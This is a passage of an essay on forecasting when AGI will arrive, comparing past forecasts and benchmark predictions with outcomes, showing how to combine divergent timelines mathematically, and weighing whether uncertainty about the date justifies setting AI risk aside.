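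Fifteen predictions that had already failed had put AI about as many years away as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a troubling sign that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But a prediction made in 1995, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 17 years away. If people had been making the same kind of forecast all along, the failed predictions should have been shorter than the others. AI Impacts therefore reads the similarity as a sign that older predictions differed from newer ones. Comparing older and newer predictions directly gives a less clear result. Predictions from before and after 2000 look much alike, but all six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole set. The chance of that happening by luck is $(1/2)^6$, or about 1.6%.

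A forecaster can keep putting human-level AI twenty years away without being biased. Suppose someone in 1960 gave it a 3.4% chance of arriving each year and never saw a reason to change that estimate. Every year, they would give even odds of it arriving within 20 years, because $0.966^{20} \approx 0.5$. If their estimate was right, the chance of sixty years passing without human-level AI was $0.5^3$, or one in eight, which is low but not low enough to show that they were wrong. Few of the people in the database gave a probability, so nobody can check most of their forecasts this way.

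### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts about tests are easier to grade because they come due within a few years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the participants gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

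| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants were too optimistic about at least one technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

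Forecasters made the same mistake later, when they had much more recent information. In November and December 2025, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel, asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 soon after the survey closed. But the sample was only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 5, and the four best earlier models had solved 3 between them, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

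Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, has also published a comparison of forecasts with results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes his own misses:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (LEAP's median expert) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33%, soon after December 2025 |
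| LiveCodeBench Pro (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

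His figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is well above the institute's. The test's problems change over time, which might explain the gap, but both scores were far above the forecasts. Todd had also been more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of points each year will greatly underestimate progress when scores are low.

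Followers of AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, did better when the site asked them at the end of 2024 and in early 2025 to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 sets of answers. Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than most AI researchers did.

| 2025 question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's result | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
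| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of the forecasters answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

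The forecasts clearly overestimated AI's abilities only on SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the test may partly explain the error. OpenAI later found that about 16% of the problems were flawed, and a system that failed all of those could score at most 84%. That was probably not a strict limit, because Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model, though OpenAI's audit showed that models could remember some of the official solutions.

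The largest proportional error was in the forecast for public concern about technology, which was more than three times the actual result. The forecasters also badly underestimated revenue. Even if they had started from a more up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple, they would have reached only $19.2 billion.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario makes enough dated predictions for people to compare it with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) express the pace of AI progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 they estimated a pace of about 65% for the quantitative predictions, and in July they raised that to about 75%. By October, Todd was citing a range of 70% to 90% from the group's later work.

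In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes $33/0.65 \approx 51$ months and ends in mid-2029. At 90%, it takes 37 months and ends in spring 2028.

These grades depend on the method of averaging. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75% in February, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the lower figure is the better guide, which counts in their favour since they were grading their own work. The scenario was also too slow in places. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

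Newspapers have often described *AI 2027* as a confident prediction that AGI would come in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* denies that its authors were ever confident of this. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year. The most likely year comes before the median if there is a long tail of later dates, so comparing 2027 with a later median exaggerates how much they changed their minds.

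A pace of 75% is a good result for such a detailed scenario, but it mostly tests the predictions for the years before AI takes over AI research. The scenario's central claim is about how fast progress becomes after that. Someone who expected 2025 trends to continue and then level off would have done about as well so far.

### Mathematics

AI researchers seem to have been most wrong about mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Mathematicians have solved only one of those problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a similar question to 277 experts in late summer 2025, and they were more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040,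 but for an easier target, which AI could meet by substantially helping someone else. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. When Todd wrote on 24 October, nobody had formally validated the result, and he thought validation could take several years. The Clay institute won't consider a solution for its prize until at least two years after publication.

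OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when the computer accepts a proof, a mathematician must check that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. Some of these results are therefore much more reliable than others, and it is too early to count the Navier–Stokes problem as solved.

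If the solution holds up, the researchers' forecast was very poor, though not absurd. Someone who thought the event equally likely every year, with even odds by 2054, would have given it about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026. One such miss could be bad luck, but superforecasters had also given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and that result isn't in dispute. These surprises are not independent, though, because models that reason at length before answering improved at the Olympiad, FrontierMath and research problems together. Forecasters who failed to foresee that one advance would have been wrong about all three.

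### From test scores to AGI

The forecasts of AGI that have come due can't show whether forecasts of AGI are also too late. Until AGI arrives, a date for it can only prove too early, so Simon's forecast has failed while one for 2100 is still open. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

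A good record of predicting test scores also does little to show whose AGI date to believe. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted scores no better than people who expected it later. Some of those who expected it later also expected high scores, but thought the tests were a poor measure of progress towards HLMI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought various global catastrophes were by 2100.

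Another reason why beating a benchmark forecast by four years need not bring HLMI four years closer is that HLMI requires every ability, so it can't arrive before the last of them. Suppose someone expected machines to match people at mathematics in 2030 and at household repairs in 2045. If machines match people at mathematics in 2026 instead, the date for HLMI is still 2045, unless their mathematical ability helps to build better robots. Progress has been uneven. Levermore (2023) checked the milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in playing games and in robotics.

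Customers have paid far more for AI than even very optimistic forecasters predicted, which suggests that the high test scores do reflect something useful. But Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

AI company leaders have mostly predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned web page, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. They include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year. The page deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and five are too few to support a firm conclusion. Todd judges the leaders more kindly, arguing that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six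 to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

That rule multiplies the leaders' waiting times by a factor of one to three. Applying it to Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026 or 2027 gives a date between the end of 2026 and the end of 2033. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, and a promise about next year's product is much easier to keep than one about AGI.

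The next set of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

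## Why do estimates differ by decades, and how can they be combined?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel had expected AGI in 2050. Anyone who doesn't completely trust either group needs to know why their forecasts are 23 years apart and how much weight to give each.

In 2026, Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND, an American research institute. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They found that forecasters often use the same name for different things. But they also observed that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

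### Where the 23 years come from

The table gives rough guesses at how much of the gap each cause could explain.

| Cause | Years it could explain |
|---|---|
| Different milestones | 1–5 |
| Delay between AGI existing and experts agreeing that it does | 0–3 |
| Assuming that nobody slows AI down | 1–5 |
| Whether current methods are enough | 5–20 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | 11–17 |

The causes overlap, so adding up the years attributed to each would count some years twice. For example, someone who thinks AGI needs a new kind of system will also expect less from AI that speeds up work on current systems.

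An SAR only has to be good at AI research, whereas LEAP's AGI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland and colleagues expect little time between the two. Someone who thinks law or management will be harder to automate than AI research might allow five years between them. Milestones are easy to confuse. In one passage about the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour, Sarma and colleagues mistakenly quote Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI, which the respondents whose forecasts produced that gap never saw.

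Some forecasters predict when a capability will exist, and others predict when it will change the economy. According to Sarma and colleagues, American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. This distinction explains little of the gap between 2027 and 2050, because both of those forecasts concern what AI can do. However, LEAP's date depends on most panellists agreeing that AGI exists, and reaching that agreement might take a few years.

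Lifland and colleagues' forecast also applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of an SAR in 2027 without a slowdown, a 25% chance of a slowdown, and a 10% chance of an SAR in 2027 even with one. Their overall probability is

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 47.5\%,$$

so 2027 is no longer more likely than not. A 25% chance of a ten-year pause would add 2.5 years to the average wait. LEAP's date has a condition too, that AGI arrives this century, and dropping it would widen the gap.

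The largest disagreements are about the technology. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who think developers mostly need to scale up current methods expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think a few new ideas are necessary tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think deep learning lacks something fundamental say the 2050s or later. One reason to doubt that scaling will be enough is that, between 2026 and 2032, developers may run out of good public text written by people. Nobody knows how well AI-generated text can replace it.

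To see how much the speed of research matters, suppose that AGI is 23 years away at the old pace, counting from the start of 2027. If the pace doubles at once and stays there, AGI arrives in mid-2038. If it instead starts at the old rate and doubles every two years, the wait $T$ satisfies

$$\int_0^T 2^{t/2}\,dt = 23,$$

which gives about 6.3 years, or spring 2033. Even this rapid acceleration doesn't bring the date forward to 2027. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 must also think that much less work remains.

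Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines whether such an acceleration could sustain itself. For that, better models must supply more research labour, the labour must produce more research, and the research must produce better models. After reading METR's study of Anthropic, he thinks better models supply much more labour than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about whether a shortage of computers for experiments will hold research back. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation, so extra labour evidently helps, but the shortage might still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but "far from inevitable".

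The evidence on the two sides also comes from different companies. METR studied Anthropic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published anything as detailed. He reports that AI handles far shorter tasks in those companies' real work than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. METR had already acknowledged that its result might not extend to messier work.

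### Why agreement is weaker support than it looks

Many forecasters change their minds at the same time because they have read the same evidence. In 2025, analysts realised that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from running them for longer on each question. Developers couldn't keep extending that time at the same rate without many more chips. The analysts therefore came to expect slower progress, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

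In November 2026, METR's report pushed forecasts the other way, leading Davidson, as well as Lifland and colleagues, to expect the full automation of AI research sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If METR's estimate is wrong, everyone who relied on it will err in the same direction.

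Forecasters also influence one another. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a little weight to company researchers who say that automated AI research is coming soon. Treating the AI Futures Project and those researchers as independent sources therefore counts some of the same opinions twice.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and that each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is as accurate as the average of

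$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation can never raise it above 2.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. The industry then used it to plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies believed they would fall behind if they missed the target. Forecasts of early AGI may similarly attract money and talent that bring it closer.

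An alarming forecast could have the opposite effect. Lifland and colleagues urged companies to pause or slow down when they published theirs. Dario Amodei had already called for a slower pace, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Donald Trump did not. If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes without an SAR, many people will say that the forecast failed, even though it applied only if the companies didn't slow down.

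### Mixing the views

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that when experts persistently disagree, people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Someone who rules out most of that range has to believe that many equally well-informed people are mistaken. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. By this he means roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

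Individual experts often have wide ranges too. That March, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord suggests that a reasonable approach is to mix the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expected later dates. The AI Futures Project does something similar within its own model. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says that each author gives weights to three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, and the model combines them.

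To make a mixture, a forecaster gives each view a weight, which is the probability that the view is right, and takes a weighted average of the views' probabilities. The following example starts at the beginning of 2027 and has four views of when AGI will arrive. On three of them, AGI has a constant hazard rate. If the median wait is $m$ years, the chance of still having no AGI after $t$ years is $2^{-t/m}$. On the fourth view, AGI never arrives. The chance of arrival within $t$ years is therefore

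$$F(t) = 0.35\left(1-2^{-t/3}\right) + 0.35\left(1-2^{-t/20}\right) + 0.20\left(1-2^{-t/60}\right).$$

The table gives the chance that AGI has arrived by the start of each year.

| View | Weight | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 3 years | 35% | 50% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| Median wait of 20 years | 35% | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| Median wait of 60 years | 20% | 3% | 23% | 57% |
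| Never | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Mixture** | | **22%** | **59%** | **79%** |

These weights are invented. The median waits are too, although the 3-year view resembles the forecasts of people who expect AI to automate AI research soon, and the 20-year view is close to LEAP's median. Different weights give quite different results:

| Weights (3 years, 20 years, 60 years, never) | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Median |
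|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, 35%, 20%, 10% | 22% | 59% | 79% | End of 2040 |
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 32% | 73% | 84% | Early 2033 |
| 10%, 35%, 35%, 20% | 10% | 37% | 62% | Mid-2068 |

The median moves by 35 years between the last two rows, and the chance of AGI by 2030 more than triples. The chance by 2100 changes proportionally less, because AGI is very likely by then under both the 3-year and the 20-year views.

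### Why not average the medians?

Averaging the median dates that people give ignores how each view spreads its probability over time. Suppose the 3-year and 60-year views each get half the weight. The average of their medians is 31.5 years, or mid-2058. But the mixture of the two views reaches a 50% chance in 2036, after less than ten years, because the 3-year view puts almost all its probability in the first decade and the 60-year view adds a little more. By mid-2058, the mixture has reached 65%.

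A wide distribution also makes early arrival more likely, which people tend to forget when they cite uncertainty as a reason to expect a late date. The mixture with the original weights has a median of about 14 years. A single view with the same median and a constant hazard rate gives a 14% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 3% chance of no AGI by 2100, while the mixture gives 22% and 21%. Ord noticed the same effect in his own forecast, where taking other people's opinions into account moved his median later but also raised his probability for very early dates.

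### What should move the weights?

The passage of time without AGI is evidence against the views that expect it soon. After ten such years, at the start of 2037, the chance of having seen no AGI is $2^{-10/3} \approx 10\%$ on the 3-year view and 100% on the "never" view. Multiplying each original weight by the corresponding chance and dividing by the total gives the new weights:

| View | Weight in 2027 | Weight in 2037 if AGI has not arrived |
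|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 3 years | 35% | 6% |
| Median wait of 20 years | 35% | 44% |
| Median wait of 60 years | 20% | 32% |
| Never | 10% | 18% |

The mixture's median then moves from the end of 2040 to 2075. Its chance of AGI in the next year falls from 8.6% in 2027 to 3.1% in 2037, even though the hazard rate within each view stays constant. Waiting can't prove the "never" view, but that view keeps gaining weight and reaches 47% if there is still no AGI at the start of 2100.

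A single year without AGI changes the weights much less. If 2027 passes without it, the weight of the 3-year view falls only from 35% to 30%, because even that view implied a 79% chance of no AGI that year. But a constant hazard rate poorly describes a forecaster who has a particular year in mind. If the 3-year view were replaced with one that put a 50% chance on AGI in 2027, the replacement's weight would fall from 35% to 22%.

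Forecasters can also revise their estimates before a predicted date passes, if progress is slower than they thought it might be. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, partly because the unusually fast progress he had thought fairly plausible for 2025 hadn't happened. A decade without AGI would be much weaker evidence that it will never arrive if AI systems took over most research during that decade than if they stopped improving.

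Positive evidence works the same way. A finding three times as likely on the 3-year view as on the others would raise that view's weight from 35% to 62%. A reader who saw two such findings and treated them as independent would raise it to 83%. If both findings relied on the same data, 62% would be closer to the right answer.

Studying a second company with the same access that METR had at Anthropic would therefore be more informative than analyzing METR's results further. Sarma and colleagues warn that such studies should measure the pace of progress as well as how much research AI does, since companies might need more automation just to maintain the old pace. Staff surveys deserve little weight. METR (2026) concluded in May that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence, partly because of its size and wording.

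To judge whether current methods are enough, Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more handle unfamiliar problems, long chains of reasoning and questions about cause and effect much better than earlier models did. Success would favour the 3-year view, and continued failure would favour the 20-year and 60-year views. But nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a model has generalised or is adapting examples from its training.

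### Are these probabilities worth anything?

Some critics think nobody should put numbers on such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a proper foundation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The same complaint applies to dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues consider whether the field is what the historian Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data may not settle the argument.

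80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts. It finds none of them especially reliable and concludes that they neither show that AGI will arrive before 2030 nor rule it out. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures. We can't tell from the evidence whether the chance by 2030 is 22% or 15%, and using invented weights to calculate a mixture doesn't make those weights any better.

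But the objection applies equally to people who are confident that AGI is far off. Someone who says the probability is unknowable can't also say that AGI certainly won't arrive by 2030, which assigns it a probability of zero. Even the 60-year view in the mixture implies a 3% chance of AGI by 2030, so the combined probability falls below 1% only if "never" gets more than 70% of the weight. A critic could reasonably reply that this result comes from assuming a constant hazard rate, and that the chance of AGI might be almost zero for the next few years and much higher later. But that is also a forecast, and the critic would have to explain why AGI is so unlikely in the early years.

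Another objection is that AGI may be too vague to have a date. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can use to plan a route even though they can't say exactly when they entered it. The term becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and he thinks AI is already in the first mist. If machines become better than people at mathematics decades before they can run a hospital, people could spend those decades arguing about whether AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several abilities separately, which would make forecasts easier to check but would leave no single date.

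## Does not knowing the date justify setting the risk aside?

Combining the published forecasts can easily give a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and a one-in-five chance that it hasn't arrived by 2100. Many people see a spread that wide and decide there is no point in worrying yet. Others set the risk aside for different reasons, such as the record of earlier alarms or the needs of people AI is harming today.

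### What dismissal requires

A precaution is normally worth taking if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. For AI, that means

$$p \times q \times k \times w \times L > C.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that machines surpass people within the period that matters, $q$ is the chance of a catastrophe if they do, and $k$ is the share of that danger the precaution would remove. $L$ is the size of the loss, $w$ is the weight we give a loss that far in the future, and $C$ is the cost of the precaution. Each common reason for dismissing the risk is a claim about this formula.

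| Reason for setting the risk aside | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The event is centuries away | $p$ or $w$ is close to zero |
| People will keep the machines under control | $q$ is close to zero |
| Nobody can do anything useful yet | $k$ is close to zero |
| Concern takes attention from present harms | $C$ is larger than it looks |
| The chance is too small to act on | The formula fails for tiny probabilities |

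The reply to someone who appeals only to the unknown date is short:

1. Setting the risk aside requires confidence that machines will surpass people very late or never, that the harm would be negligible, or that precautions would be useless or too expensive.
2. A person who doesn't know the date can't be confident that it is late.
3. The date has no bearing on how much harm the machines would do, and ignorance of it doesn't show that precautions would fail.
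4. So not knowing the date doesn't justify setting the risk aside.

I think the argument is sound, but it proves little. Nobody knows when someone will make a room-temperature superconductor, and that is no reason to fear one. Uncertainty about the date doesn't change $q$. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion can accept all four steps and still do nothing.

Price made a slightly different argument in 2013. He saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humanity would survive the transition in reasonable shape, and concluded that there was cause for concern. That lack of grounds is a good reason to investigate, as he was proposing to do in Cambridge, but it isn't evidence of danger, so it is a much weaker reason for drastic action.

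### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who worked on AI at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known claim that the danger is too remote. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he wrote that worrying about an evil superintelligence today is "like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars". In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he didn't know how to work productively on anything so distant.

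Ng thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. The translation programs of the time had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people. This was a fair reason to think something was missing, but it doesn't justify an estimate of "hundreds of years". People who now say AGI needs a few new ideas tend to expect it in the 2030s or 2040s. Agreeing with Ng about the date would mean putting nearly all the probability after 2100, which the median LEAP expert did not do.

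His point about productive work is harder to answer. Before the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, nobody could have written useful safety rules for a reactor. If the machines that surpass us turn out to be nothing like present ones, work on present ones may be wasted, however soon the new machines arrive. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He also thinks the comparison with Mars is false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggests instead comparing AI research to a plan to send the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

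Overpopulation is also a slow problem that a census would reveal decades ahead. If AI systems start improving AI systems, people might have only a year or two to deal with the problem after noticing it. Ng's comparison holds only if the warning would be long.

### Seat belts, aliens and an asteroid

To argue for taking the risk seriously, Price borrowed a comparison from Tallinn, who likens work on AI risk to wearing a seat belt. Most people agree that wearing one makes sense, even though a crash is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes injuries worse. They also don't know when they might crash, but few would give that as a reason not to wear a belt.

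The seat-belt comparison works only for precautions with small drawbacks. A belt costs almost nothing and doesn't slow the car, while a long pause in AI development would delay new medicines and whatever else the machines might provide. Governments also know from millions of crashes how often cars collide and how many lives belts save, but nobody has a record like that for superintelligence. And a driver can buckle up alone, whereas Price describes humanity's fate as being in the hands of "a very large and poorly organized committee".

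*Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, imagines a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly tell the aliens to call when they got here. In Russell's later version, recounted in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

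Here nobody knows the exact date or whether the visitors are friendly, and preparing still seems obviously right. But the message leaves no doubt that the aliens will arrive and will be superior, which are the two things most in dispute about AI. Humans also had no part in choosing the aliens' purposes, whereas engineers decide how to build and train an AI system, can test weaker versions first, and could decide not to build the next one. Because people have more influence over AI than they would over aliens, the comparison exaggerates the danger but also understates how much good an early start could do.

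Russell's other comparison is with an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He says nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could say how long it would take to develop. The comparison shows that a distant harm can be urgent. It doesn't help when the date is unknown or the danger is disputed, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and nobody doubts what a large impact does. Unlike AI, an asteroid also brings no benefits that precautions might delay.

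A closer parallel is an asteroid that might miss. In February 2025, NASA briefly put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Astronomers tracked it with some of the world's best telescopes until the estimate fell almost to zero. A 3% chance justified finding out more but not evacuating anyone. However, astronomers could expect a few weeks of observation to settle the question, and nobody can expect the uncertainty about AI to be settled that way.

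### Worthless forecasts and false alarms

Someone who rejects all AGI forecasts as worthless can't rely on the ones that predict it will arrive late. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that ten experts would give ten different answers about when AGI will arrive. He concluded that at least some groups should prepare for it. He also said that hardly anyone expected AGI in less than 20 years, which is no longer true.

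A more careful sceptic might say that no probability at all is justified, so the formula can't be applied. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. I agree that the choice is unavoidable, but that doesn't make the cautious option better. Someone with no idea of the probabilities can't tell whether a particular precaution would help or make things worse.

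Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a separate objection in a passage that Russell quotes: "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared." Etzioni attributed this fear to ignorance of what the new technology would do. Russell answers that Turing, Good, Minsky and the mathematician Norbert Wiener all raised concerns about AI, and that none of them was ignorant of the subject.

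That answers the charge of ignorance, but the record of false alarms is a separate objection. If experts have sounded a hundred alarms about new technology and ninety-nine were false, the next one is probably false too. Whether to ignore it depends on how much harm would come from dismissing a true alarm and how much from acting on a false one. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which treat many people who turn out to be fine so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Even a 1% chance that an alarm is true can therefore be too high to ignore if the harm is bad enough and checking takes little effort.

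The record of false alarms about extinction is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct warning. Smaller disasters leave survivors, and the record of warnings about them is mixed. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, warned against launching *Challenger* in January 1986 because cold could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100.

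Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. As a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights. This seems far too strict to be useful, because nobody could show that adopting a new technology, or doing without it, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of causing catastrophe. His principle is much more convincing as a rule for deciding what to study than what to forbid. The *Challenger* engineers also had specific evidence about a part they had designed. Price admits that expertise was exceptionally clear-cut in that case, whereas leading AI researchers are on both sides of this dispute.

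### What a distant harm weighs

Even a certain catastrophe might matter less if it were far enough away. Economists express this with a discount rate $r$, which gives a harm $t$ years ahead a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}.$$

| Years until the harm | Weight at 3% a year | Weight at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 99% |
| 50 | 23% | 95% |
| 100 | 5% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.00004% | 61% |

The choice of discount rate determines nearly all of the weight a catastrophe gets on Ng's timescale, but it matters much less on the timescale of most current forecasts. Even at 3% a year, a catastrophe in 2050, the median LEAP expert's date for AGI, keeps about half its weight.

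Not knowing the date of a catastrophe raises the weight it gets after discounting. Suppose it is equally likely to come in 10 years or in 90, an average wait of 50 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, its average weight is $(74\% + 7\%)/2 \approx 41\%$, compared with 23% if it were certain to come in 50 years. The early possibility adds more than the late one takes away, because the weight falls fastest at the start.

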